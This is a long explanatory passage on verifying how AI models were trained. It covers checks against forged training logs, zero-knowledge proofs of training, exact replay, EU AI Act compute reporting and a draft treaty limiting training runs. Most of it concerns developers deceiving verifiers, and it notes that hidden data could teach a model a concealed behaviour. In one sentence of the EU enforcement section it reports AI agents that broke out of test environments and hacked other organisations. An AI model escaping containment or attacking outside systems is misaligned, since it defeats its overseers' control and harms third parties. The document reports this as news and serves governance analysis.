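A forger who wants to fit data to invented checkpoints now has a circular problem. To make a batch push the weights in a particular direction, the forger must know what the weights will be when the model reaches that batch. But changing a single character of the data changes the hash, and with it the starting weights and the entire order of the data, so the model no longer reaches the batch when the forger planned. The number that the developer chooses allows several experiments on the same data, but a forger can find a convenient order only by repeated guessing.

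Choi and colleagues also adopted a tolerance that depends on how far the weights moved:

distance(replayed weights, logged weights) ÷ average distance moved in the segment < ε

The average covers the logged segment and its replay. A segment that hardly moves no longer passes automatically, because the noise is large compared with its movement.

### What each checkpoint remembers

Replay is still expensive, and the verifier can afford it only for a few segments. For the others, Choi and colleagues use a test based on memory. Shortly after training on a passage, a model predicts that passage a little better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. They measured it as

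memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

where the loss is a score for how badly the model predicts a text. If the log is honest, memorisation of each segment's data is highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. A made-up checkpoint hasn't learned anything from the data listed next to it, so the peak is missing.

The verifier needs only 1% of the passages for this and doesn't have to train anything. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% of the compute used in the original training, assuming that running a model takes a third as much compute as training it. At that level, a verifier can test every segment and replay only the suspicious ones.

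The same measurements show whether a developer skipped some of the data it listed. Skipped passages should look like unseen text, so a tenth of them should score as low as the 10% least memorised unseen passages. If only 2% of the listed passages score that low, the developer can have skipped at most about 20% of them, since a tenth of any larger share would exceed 2%.

They trained GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving 18 checkpoints, and then simulated several kinds of cheating:

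| What the developer did | What gave it away |
| --- | --- |
| Switched to a different run after the 9th checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the data before the switch |
| Invented all the checkpoints after the 5th by blending two sets of weights | Loss on unseen text looked normal, but the memorisation peaks were missing |
| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | The estimated limit on skipped data rose with the true amount |
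| Added 50% more web text, or 5% more text from a site for computer code | The memorisation test found nothing, but the weights moved unusually far |

The memorisation pattern also appeared in the 70-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. It was clearer in the larger model. The effect seems to be weaker near the end of a run, when developers reduce the learning rate.

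Choi and colleagues say their defences defeat every published attack on proof-of-learning. They tested this for made-up and spliced checkpoints. For attacks in which the forger chooses favourable data or starting weights, they ran no simulation and rely on the argument about the seed, which seems sound as long as the hash function is secure.

### What it still misses

Undeclared extra data is the biggest gap. The verifier can't test whether the model remembers a passage that the verifier has never seen, so the only sign is that the weights moved too far, and a small addition doesn't move them enough to notice. Spreading the extra data over the whole run doesn't help the developer much. If half the segments contain some, and a replay always reveals it, replaying five random segments has a 97% chance of catching at least one. But if only 1% of the segments do, even 100 replays miss all of them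 more than a third of the time.

A developer could therefore add a modest amount of forbidden text, or a small set of examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour. Choi and colleagues list other possible attacks, but they didn't test whether any would work without making the model worse. A developer could edit the weights very slightly by hand, or report a higher learning rate than it used so that the extra weight changes caused by hidden data looked normal. It could also combine several tricks that would each fail alone.

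The scheme also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. The seed depends on a dataset that is complete before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own training data during training. Developers can add datasets in stages, with a new seed for each, as long as every stage is large. That covers continued pretraining on newer text, but not training on the model's own attempts at tasks. This limitation matters much more now than in 2023 because post-training has grown so much.

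### At the size of a frontier run

By the counting formula, training that GPT-2 took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, and pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 500,000 times as many. The image networks in the earlier papers were smaller still; ResNet-20 has about 270,000 parameters. Nobody in this line of work measured how far a replay drifts when thousands of chips train one model, so nobody knows what tolerance a frontier run would need or how much a forger could hide within that tolerance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists scaling proof-of-learning and making it resist attacks as two unsolved problems.

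The drift also determines how many checkpoints the developer must keep. One copy of DeepSeek-V3's weights takes about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Here is what two different intervals would mean for its pretraining:

| Checkpoints | Storage for the weights | Time to replay one segment on 2,048 H800s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18, as in the GPT-2 experiment | 24 terabytes | 3 days |
| 6,500, or one every 12 steps of the ResNet run | 8,700 terabytes | 12 minutes |

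Even the larger amount is within reach of a company that can train such a model. The verifier's difficulty is getting a cluster big enough to run the model, preferably with the same type of chips, since different hardware adds differences of its own. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that replayed every run in full would need as much compute as all the developers together. Their less demanding tests would still take 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations for a run in the middle of the range for GPT-4.5, about as much as pretraining DeepSeek-V3. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do that in a day.

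Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because the verifier has to load the real weights and data. Jia and colleagues suggested cryptographic methods that let two parties compute on data that neither reveals, though this takes more computation. Fang and colleagues propose that the developer publish only hashes and use a secure channel to send the verifier the few batches it requests. Choi and colleagues note that the developer could hand over hashes and bring the full files only to a secure cluster for the check, much as Shavit had proposed. For any of these methods, rival states would first have to agree on a place or procedure that both sides trust.

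A cryptographic proof of the whole computation would remove the need for replay, and so for the tolerance that the forgers exploited. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues thought this countermeasure would work but would require an overwhelming amount of extra computation. In 2023, Choi and colleagues still found such methods impractically slow.

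## Zero-knowledge proofs of training: the 2026 design for frontier runs

By 2026, cryptographic proofs were still far too slow to cover a frontier training run. That June, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the slowness came from how the proofs had been built. They described a different design, not yet built, which they think could reach a working prototype in about 36 months.

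### What earlier systems proved

Most zero-knowledge systems for AI prove that the model weights a developer has committed to turn a given input into a given output. A few prove a step of training, which is harder because the step also works backwards through the model and updates the weights.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to make the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZKML | One answer | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | About an hour |
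| zkLLM | One pass through the model | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes |
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds |

VeriLoRA's time is short for a model of that size because the developer freezes the large model and trains only a small add-on. The Kaizen figure comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

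A training run has many thousands of steps. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing protocols prove the whole process, starting from the data and a random seed. Software can fold the proofs of all the steps into one certificate, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). The certificate is quick to check, but the developer still has to prove every step.

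Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, so its 16,384 chips would need more than 100,000 years to produce the proof. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original, which would still require about 2,000 years or more on the same chips.

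### Exact sums and rounded sums

Earlier systems also prove a different computation from the one the chips performed. These proofs rely on exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas a GPU rounds after almost every operation.

Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and returns 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A proof system working in exact arithmetic would get 1,008, which the chip doesn't return in either order.

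Rounding differences hardly matter for a single answer, but they build up over a training run, as Jia's group had found when it replayed whole runs. A proof in exact arithmetic would therefore describe a run that ended in different weights from the ones the developer released. Because of this mismatch, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) guarantees correctness only "under quantization/approximation tolerances". Forgers had already used a different kind of tolerance to defeat proof-of-learning.

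Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the chips' own arithmetic. Their system would split each number into its sign, exponent and digits, all whole numbers, and check that the results follow the chip's published rounding rules. They estimate that checking one multiplication and one addition this way takes about 90 constraints, the small equations that a proof system checks. The developer also has to make its chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that it can reproduce its results to the last bit.

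### How the design works

Before training, the developer writes a complete description of one training step, including the shape of the model, the number formats, the order of additions and the way it shuffles the data. It hashes this description, the dataset and the starting weights, and publishes a single code that commits it to all three while keeping the description secret.

For a large file, the developer builds a Merkle tree by cutting the file into pieces, hashing each piece, and then hashing the codes in pairs until one code, the root, remains. To show that a piece belongs to the file, the developer reveals the piece and one neighbouring code from each level below the root, which comes to 30 codes for a file of a billion pieces.

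The verifier then picks random examples from the dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the description. This shows that the description matches a program that runs.

During the run, the chips compute roots for six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. The developer publishes the codes as a chain, in which each link is a hash of the previous link, the step number, the new weights and a record of the network traffic. If the developer later changed one step, every link after it would change too.

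The traffic record comes from a tap, a device the verifier attaches to the cables between servers. Without it, the developer would be the only source of the codes and could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place.

The verifier chooses which steps to check using a random number that it commits to before training and reveals only after signing the last link of the chain. The developer therefore can't know in advance which steps the verifier will check, and the verifier can't change its selection after seeing the run. To check a run while it is still going, the verifier divides it into stretches and uses a new random number for each. If the developer can't produce the data for a selected step, the developer fails the check, and the verifier doesn't pick another step.

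To answer a challenge, the developer reruns the step on ordinary GPUs. A zero-knowledge program then checks that the results match the published codes and recalculates a random sample of them, usually 4,605 entries from each large matrix. If 1% of a matrix's entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 1 in 10²⁰.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, checking every entry in a training step would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, while checking only a sample takes 2.6 × 10¹³, roughly 200,000 times fewer. Most of the saving over earlier systems comes from this sampling and from proving only some of the steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say their design costs about five orders of magnitude less than Baker's estimate, but a proof of every operation would give the verifier stronger assurance.

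### How many steps to check

If a share f of the steps is false and the verifier checks n steps at random, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the steps are false and the verifier checks 60 at random, the chance that every check misses is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching the developer. These odds are almost the same for a run of a million steps as for a run of ten thousand.

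Smaller cheats are much harder to find. The table uses the design's estimate that proving one full training step at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B costs $14,000, and its assumption that the whole run costs $100 million.

| Share of steps that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one | Cost of the checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | $0.8 million |
| 1% | 299 | $4.2 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $42 million |

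The design's suggested budget is only $326,000, which covers ten full-step checks, 10,000 single-operation checks at $12 each, and some checks of intermediate size. The ten full-step checks would have just a 40% chance of catching a developer that cheated on 5% of steps. The single-operation checks would almost certainly expose a developer that faked whole steps, but they could miss one that altered a few operations in each step.

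How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to hide. A developer that secretly trains on twice the declared data has to use undeclared examples in half its steps, and seven checks would catch it with 99% probability. Catching 10% more data with the same probability takes 49 checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore think enforcing a limit on compute would cost only $15,000 to $25,000 per run. But if the developer slips forbidden examples into a single step out of 100,000, even 1,000 checks have only a 1% chance of finding it.

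A failed check doesn't prove cheating either. Chips occasionally make undetected errors, and the design's own estimate is 100 to 1,000 of them in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. A cheater could try to pass off false steps as chip errors, and nobody yet has a reliable test to tell them apart.

### What the tap adds, and what it needs

The tap can also be used to count training steps, because servers training one model together have to exchange results at every step. If a developer ran more steps than it declared, the tap would record more exchanges than there are links in the developer's chain.

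The design allows two kinds of tap. The stronger is a separate device that belongs to the verifier. The weaker is the developer's own network card running signed software, which is quicker to deploy but easier for a capable state to subvert. The security analysis assumes that nobody has compromised the tap or set it up to help the developer cheat.

Neither kind is ready. The verifier's device would have to hash at least 400 gigabits a second, and no open, formally verified product does that. It would also have to match the bytes on the cable to the numbers in the training run, but Nvidia's communication software has no stable public format for those bytes, and the format changes with the software's settings.

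*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also relies on taps but would place them on the links that connect groups of servers to the outside, which carry requests and text. The links between training servers carry far more data and are much harder to tap. Monitoring training would require either a perimeter as large as the whole cluster or taps that sample the traffic.

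Cankaya proposes a way for the developer to check that the verifier's device isn't stealing secrets. The device taps the traffic and sends out only hashes, through a fibre that a piece of fused glass splits in two, so the developer receives exactly what the verifier receives. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and can see whether the device has sent anything else. The glass splitter is also much easier to inspect than a chip.

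Baker's group considers taps promising because states could add some versions to existing chips, but thinks the strongest versions need redesigned hardware.

### Measured costs and projected costs

The design's headline figure is an overhead of 2% to 10% for a run like Llama 3.1 405B.

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing the order of additions | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model and 8 GPUs |
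| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Target; a current version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Answering challenges | About 0.3% | Estimate |
| Storing the weights of 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Under 0.1% | Estimate |

These figures are mostly projections. Only the overhead of the fixed order was measured on a complete training step, and it rose from 1.6% with training texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with texts of 8,192. Large runs also split single matrices between the GPUs in a server. In tests of that arrangement, the only settings that gave repeatable results reduced communication speed by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing special software to avoid this slowdown, and they leave the slowdown out of their total.

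The design's estimates of proving time assume that a GPU can prove a million constraints a second, which its designers concede may be optimistic. At that rate, 1,024 GPUs would take about seven hours to prove one full training step.

One checkpoint of a model with 405 billion parameters takes 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 checkpoints take 81 terabytes. To let the verifier pick any step from a run of 100,000 steps, the developer would have to store 81,000 terabytes, or keep fewer checkpoints and recompute the steps in between.

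The 36-month estimate depends on progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward half of a training step in the chips' real arithmetic, which nobody has done for a language model of even a million parameters. If that turns out to be impossible, the protocol would need a redesign.

Researchers writing later in 2026 did not treat the problem as solved. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, listed the design among "formal sketches". Cankaya kept zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback to use "if and when they mature". In October, Liang and colleagues still called it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model.

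Liang's team has the developer prove something easier, namely how well a finished checkpoint predicts some test text. The developer commits to the checkpoint before the auditor chooses the text, so it can't train on the text first. The main operations take 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion parameters, however long the training run was. The proof is useful for checking claims about ability or safety, and an unusually good score on a particular document would suggest that the developer had trained on it. But it doesn't show how much compute the developer used, or when.

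### The runs it does not cover

The design covers the pretraining of dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, fits that description better than the leading models of 2026 do.

DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, so the parameters that process each token are selected during the run. The developer would have to commit to those selections as well, and the proof would have to check them. The traffic between servers also depends on the selections, which makes the tap harder to use.

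Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap, as it was for the scheme of Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, because the developer can't commit to data that the model hasn't generated yet. A proof would have to cover how the model generated each attempt and how the grader scored it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that a fixed rule can grade, such as mathematics and code. If GPT-5's post-training took twice as much compute as its pretraining, which is the top of Epoch AI's range, a proof limited to pretraining would cover only a third of the total.

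The design also assumes that the verifier can watch every link between servers. When a developer splits a run across several sites, different companies may control the links, and the taps' records have to agree despite delays and clock differences.

The taps also can't capture traffic inside a server, which travels over Nvidia's faster NVLink connections. In the racks that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, NVLink joins 72 GPUs, so a job that fits in one rack could run with almost no traffic past a tap. This is a particular problem for reinforcement learning, because many racks can generate attempts separately and send only the results.

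Its designers say each of these could be added to the design without starting again. Until then, the proof would cover only one part of a frontier model's training.

### Running it again, exactly

Fixing the order of additions also lets a verifier check training without a cryptographic proof of the arithmetic. If two computers get the same result to the last bit, the verifier can repeat the training and compare hashes, and need not allow for small numerical differences.

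Different chips give slightly different results, which makes it difficult to check a training run by repeating it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, had the chips calculate with extra digits and then round, which removes most differences. Where a value fell close to a rounding boundary, the trainer recorded which way it had rounded, and the auditor rounded the same way. Three types of Nvidia GPU then produced identical copies of a 23-million-parameter model and of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. However, the auditor had to repeat the whole run.

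Verde, built by Arun's team, is for a customer who pays two companies to train the same model and gets two different results. A referee compares the hashes of their checkpoints to find where they first disagree. In a run of 100,000 steps with 100 checkpoints, this narrows the dispute to 1,000 steps. The companies repeat those steps with a checkpoint every 10, which narrows it to 10 steps, and then repeat those 10 with a checkpoint after each. This identifies the first disputed step after they have redone about 1% of the run. The referee then finds the first operation in that step on which they disagree and performs that one operation itself.

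The referee always reaches the right answer if at least one of the companies is honest. The method that makes their chips produce matching results slowed training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by about 60%, and paying for two runs at least doubles the cost. This is still thousands of times cheaper than a cryptographic proof of the same work. But the referee needs the starting weights and the training data, and while a company might show these to a customer, a state would not show them to a rival.

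Liu and Sharma avoid the second run by checking during training. At every step, their program records a short fingerprint of the weights and adds it to a signed chain. It then picks about 1% of the steps at random and immediately replays them. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by at most 19%. The method also detected undeclared extra data that the memorisation test of Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud had missed.

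By the sampling formula, replaying 1% of the steps would give a more than 99% chance of catching a developer that faked 500 of them, but only a 1% chance of catching a single false step. A more serious weakness is that the checking program runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. This may be good enough for a public leaderboard of research results, but a state could assign a team of experts to break the program.

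| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | What the verifier relies on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 zero-knowledge design | None as a whole | 2–10% of training (projected) | An honest tap and random checks |
| Srivastava and colleagues (2024) | 117 million parameters | A second full run | An auditor who may see the data |
| Verde (2025) | 1 billion parameters | About 60% slower, plus a second full run | At least one honest trainer |
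| Liu and Sharma (2026) | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% slower | A program that the developer can't tamper with |

Under Cankaya's plan A for rival states, the verifier would exactly replay a small random sample of the work in a sealed room at the developer's site.

### Proving when a run took place

Commitments can also date a run. Suppose a public lottery draws an unpredictable number at noon on 1 March. The developer feeds this number and the hash of its dataset into the program that generates the starting weights. It publishes its commitments on 3 March and a commitment to the finished weights on 20 June.

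Like Anna's printed codes, the commitment of 3 March shows that the dataset existed by then. By itself, it doesn't show when training began, since the developer could have finished the model a year earlier. But the run can't have begun before noon on 1 March, because its starting weights were generated from a lottery number that nobody knew until then. The commitment of 20 June shows that the run had finished by that date, so it lasted at most 111 days.

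The verifier needs proof that the starting weights came from the lottery number and that the training steps lead from those weights to the finished ones. The June design covers the steps but not the origin of the starting weights. A developer could therefore train a model in secret for months, declare the half-finished weights to be its starting point, and then prove the rest of the run honestly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a check on the starting weights' origin as a future upgrade.

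The scheme of Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud already ties the starting weights to a seed. It would also give an earliest date for the training if the short number that goes into the seed came from a public draw instead of the developer. Liu and Sharma's chain begins with a one-time random number and a timestamp, but the verifier has to trust the program that recorded them.

For GPT-6 Astra, such dates would have limited the number of days its chips could have run, a figure that OpenAI left out. In 111 days, 100,000 Blackwells can perform at most about 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 16-bit format. But even a perfect date would apply only to that run. A developer could secretly train another model earlier and use it to write the training data for the declared run.

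## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold that rests on the developer's own count

Cryptographic proofs of training are years from practical use, but the EU already has a law that depends on how much compute was used to train a model. Under that law, developers count their own compute and report the total, and the European Commission can fine them if it is false.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It classes such a model as having "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause harm across the EU. The model's provider (the company that puts it on the EU market) must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶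 FLOP.

According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the EU chose a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations to capture the most advanced models. GPT-4 probably took about twice that. The 100,000 chips OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra could pass the threshold in about 28 hours at 40% of their peak speed. The largest developers are now so far over the threshold that a precise count matters mostly for companies a step behind them.

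The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but not enforcement against providers of general-purpose models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The European Commission's *Article 51* text, current to 27 July 2026, still has the 10²⁵ threshold and shows no amendment to it. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, without a new law.

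### What goes into the count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply the rule. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A provider must estimate its total compute before the large pretraining run starts, on the reasoning that reserving so many chips requires a plan. If the estimate is over 10²⁵, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining its method. If the estimate is lower, the provider must monitor its compute use and notify the Commission if the total later exceeds the threshold. The Commission should therefore have a dated record of each large run's planned size, which outsiders lack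 for Astra, but it keeps such information confidential.

Providers may estimate training compute by any method, as long as they believe the true total is within 30% of the figure they report. The guidelines describe the two formulas that outsiders use, one based on chips and time and the other on parameters and tokens. An operation counts the same in any number format. A provider that knows its chip-hours but not its utilisation can stay within the margin by assuming 40%, because the usual range of 30% to 50% puts the true total within 25% of that estimate.

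The general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, with some exceptions:

| Compute used for | Counts? |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Writing synthetic training data that isn't public, including data the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier weights that the developer built into the model | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
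| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which grades answers during post-training | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No |

The list doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, but the general rule seems to cover it. The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning look a lot like private synthetic data, so discarded attempts would probably count too.

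The exception for distillation is large. If a company trains a big model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses its outputs to train a small one with 5 × 10²⁴, the small model's total includes the compute used to generate those outputs, but none of the 4 × 10²⁶. If the company never sells the big model in the EU, the Act may not cover that one either. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal work essential to a product, but lawyers could argue about whether generating training data qualifies.

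The count covers the model's whole lifecycle, which the Commission defines as starting with the large pretraining run and including everything the same provider does to the model afterwards. A developer that keeps post-training one base model and selling the results under new names therefore adds to a single total. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 summary uses "lifecycle" without defining it. If OpenAI meant the word as the Commission does, the later releases that the summary covers come from the same pretraining run.

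A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Often the company won't know the original figure. If it can't estimate that figure either, the limit for modifying a model with systemic risk is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What the Commission can check

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91* (European Commission online edition), it can demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

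If the documents aren't enough, *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the source code, the weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can demand every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and more if the evaluation needs it. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors did.

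These powers are better suited to finding out what a model can do than how much compute its training took. Inspectors with the weights could count the parameters, but not the tokens the developer used or the hours the chips ran. The hosting infrastructure may be far from the training cluster. For the compute total, the Commission would mostly depend on the company's records. Comparing the counts from each formula would expose mistakes but, as with DeepSeek-V3's figures, not careful lies.

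A company that undercounted could still be reported by its staff. Many engineers know roughly how big a run was, and the European Commission's AI Office now has a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Businesses that build products on a model can also complain, but the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, and the duty to notify is in Article 52. A business that suspected an undercount would presumably have to complain that the provider was neglecting its safety duties.

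The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a breach. It can also restrict the model or order its withdrawal. The provider first gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can see the Commission's evidence. If the case rested on an outside estimate, they would examine every assumption in it.

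So far the Commission has only asked questions. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal compliance dialogues as the preferred first step. According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

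In October, the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. On 6 December, it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. These cases do not concern training compute, and there is no public sign that the Commission has challenged any developer's count.

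The AI Office has modest capacity to do so. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported before August that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### What the public summary reveals

The public never sees the compute notification, but it does see the training-data summary, which providers must publish by the time the model goes on the EU market. The European Commission requires the summary to give the period in which the provider's crawlers collected web pages. If the model builds on another general-purpose model already on the EU market, the provider must name that model and refer to its summary, so an unreleased base model can go unnamed. The provider must also say whether it trained on its users' data and list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped (small companies can list fewer).

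The summary doesn't include the dates when training began or ended. If the provider trains the model on more data, it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant, so a single summary can cover a long stretch of development. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

The size ranges are broad, but the top one, "More than 10 trillion tokens", sets a minimum that can help an outsider estimate compute. By the counting formula, a model with 167 billion active parameters would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on 10 trillion tokens. An outsider who was confident that a model in this range had more active parameters than that could conclude that it was over the threshold. For smaller models, the range doesn't show whether they passed the threshold, and the summary has no field for the number of parameters.

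### A model near the line

Suppose an outside researcher estimates that a model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, accurate to within a factor of three, Epoch AI's best grade. The true figure is then probably between 2.7 × 10²⁴ and 2.4 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the range covers 90% of them, the model has about a 37% chance of exceeding the threshold.

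That is much too weak to justify a fine, but it is enough for the Commission to request information under Article 91. Such a request only has to be necessary for assessing compliance, and the Commission doesn't have to show that a breach is likely.

The company's answer might not settle the matter either. If it also reports 8.0 × 10²⁴, the true total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵ under the 30% margin. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ leaves it unclear whether the true total is above 10²⁵. A company whose real total was 1.2 × 10²⁵ could report 9.5 × 10²⁴ and, if anyone found out, blame the difference on honest estimation error. The outside estimate could not be used to disprove the reported figure, since it is consistent with every total from 2.7 × 10²⁴ up.

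The scope of the estimate matters at least as much. Outsiders usually estimate the compute used for pretraining, whereas the legal total also includes post-training and generating private synthetic data. If 8 × 10²⁴ is exactly right for pretraining, more than 25% in additional compute would put the model over the threshold. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-5's post-training added between 10% and 200% to its pretraining compute. The most useful question for the regulator to ask is therefore probably how much compute the company used after pretraining.

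DeepSeek V4-Pro is a real model in nearly this position. Its published parameter and token counts give 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, so post-training that used little more than 3% of that amount would have pushed it over the threshold. It very likely did cross, although the formula alone puts it below. Using the wrong parameter count would cause a much larger error. The Commission's simplified formula multiplies by all the parameters and is given only for dense models. Applied to V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, it would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

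The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or how widely people use it, whatever its compute. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to such a model. When a model is this close to the threshold, testing it would probably be quicker than arguing about the compute count.

### Is compute the right thing to measure?

The main criticism of the threshold is that compute predicts a model's capabilities less and less well. Pretraining took a third of the threshold for DeepSeek-V3 and nearly four times the threshold for Llama 3.1 405B, yet Llama performs no better. Of the two, the Act presumes only Llama to be dangerous enough for the extra duties.

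Newer training methods make this worse. The tenfold reduction in pretraining compute that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning techniques would take a model from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the threshold, to 5 × 10²⁴, under it. Distillation is a bigger problem, because the small model inherits abilities that came from the teacher's compute, which the legal count leaves out. The rule could even encourage companies to shift their effort to work whose compute isn't counted.

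The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for abilities, but defends using it on practical grounds. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, which providers can work out reasonably easily and in advance. Capability tests can only be run once the model exists, and their scores are easy to manipulate.

Defenders can add that the threshold is only a first filter. A provider that crosses it can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The standard for "most advanced" rises over time, so a model at 1.2 × 10²⁵ has a better case in late 2026 than in 2024. But the provider has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

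This addresses the complaint that the filter catches harmless models, which creates some paperwork for their providers. It works less well for dangerous models that the filter misses. The Commission can still designate those, but it has to notice them first, and it would usually do so after release, too late for the early warning that justified counting compute.

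## Treaty proposals: how limits on training would be verified between rival states

A government that suspects another of hiding a training run can't demand its records or fine it, as the Commission can with a company, so a treaty on training would need its own system of checks. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building AI that outperforms people at every mental task, published a full draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist, but they give figures for almost everything, so an outsider can work out what verification would involve.

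### What the draft would limit

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, get approval, use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are very low. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 is 50 times the ban's threshold. Companies could keep running the models they already had but couldn't train better ones. The separate limit on post-training exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, which no treaty could recall.

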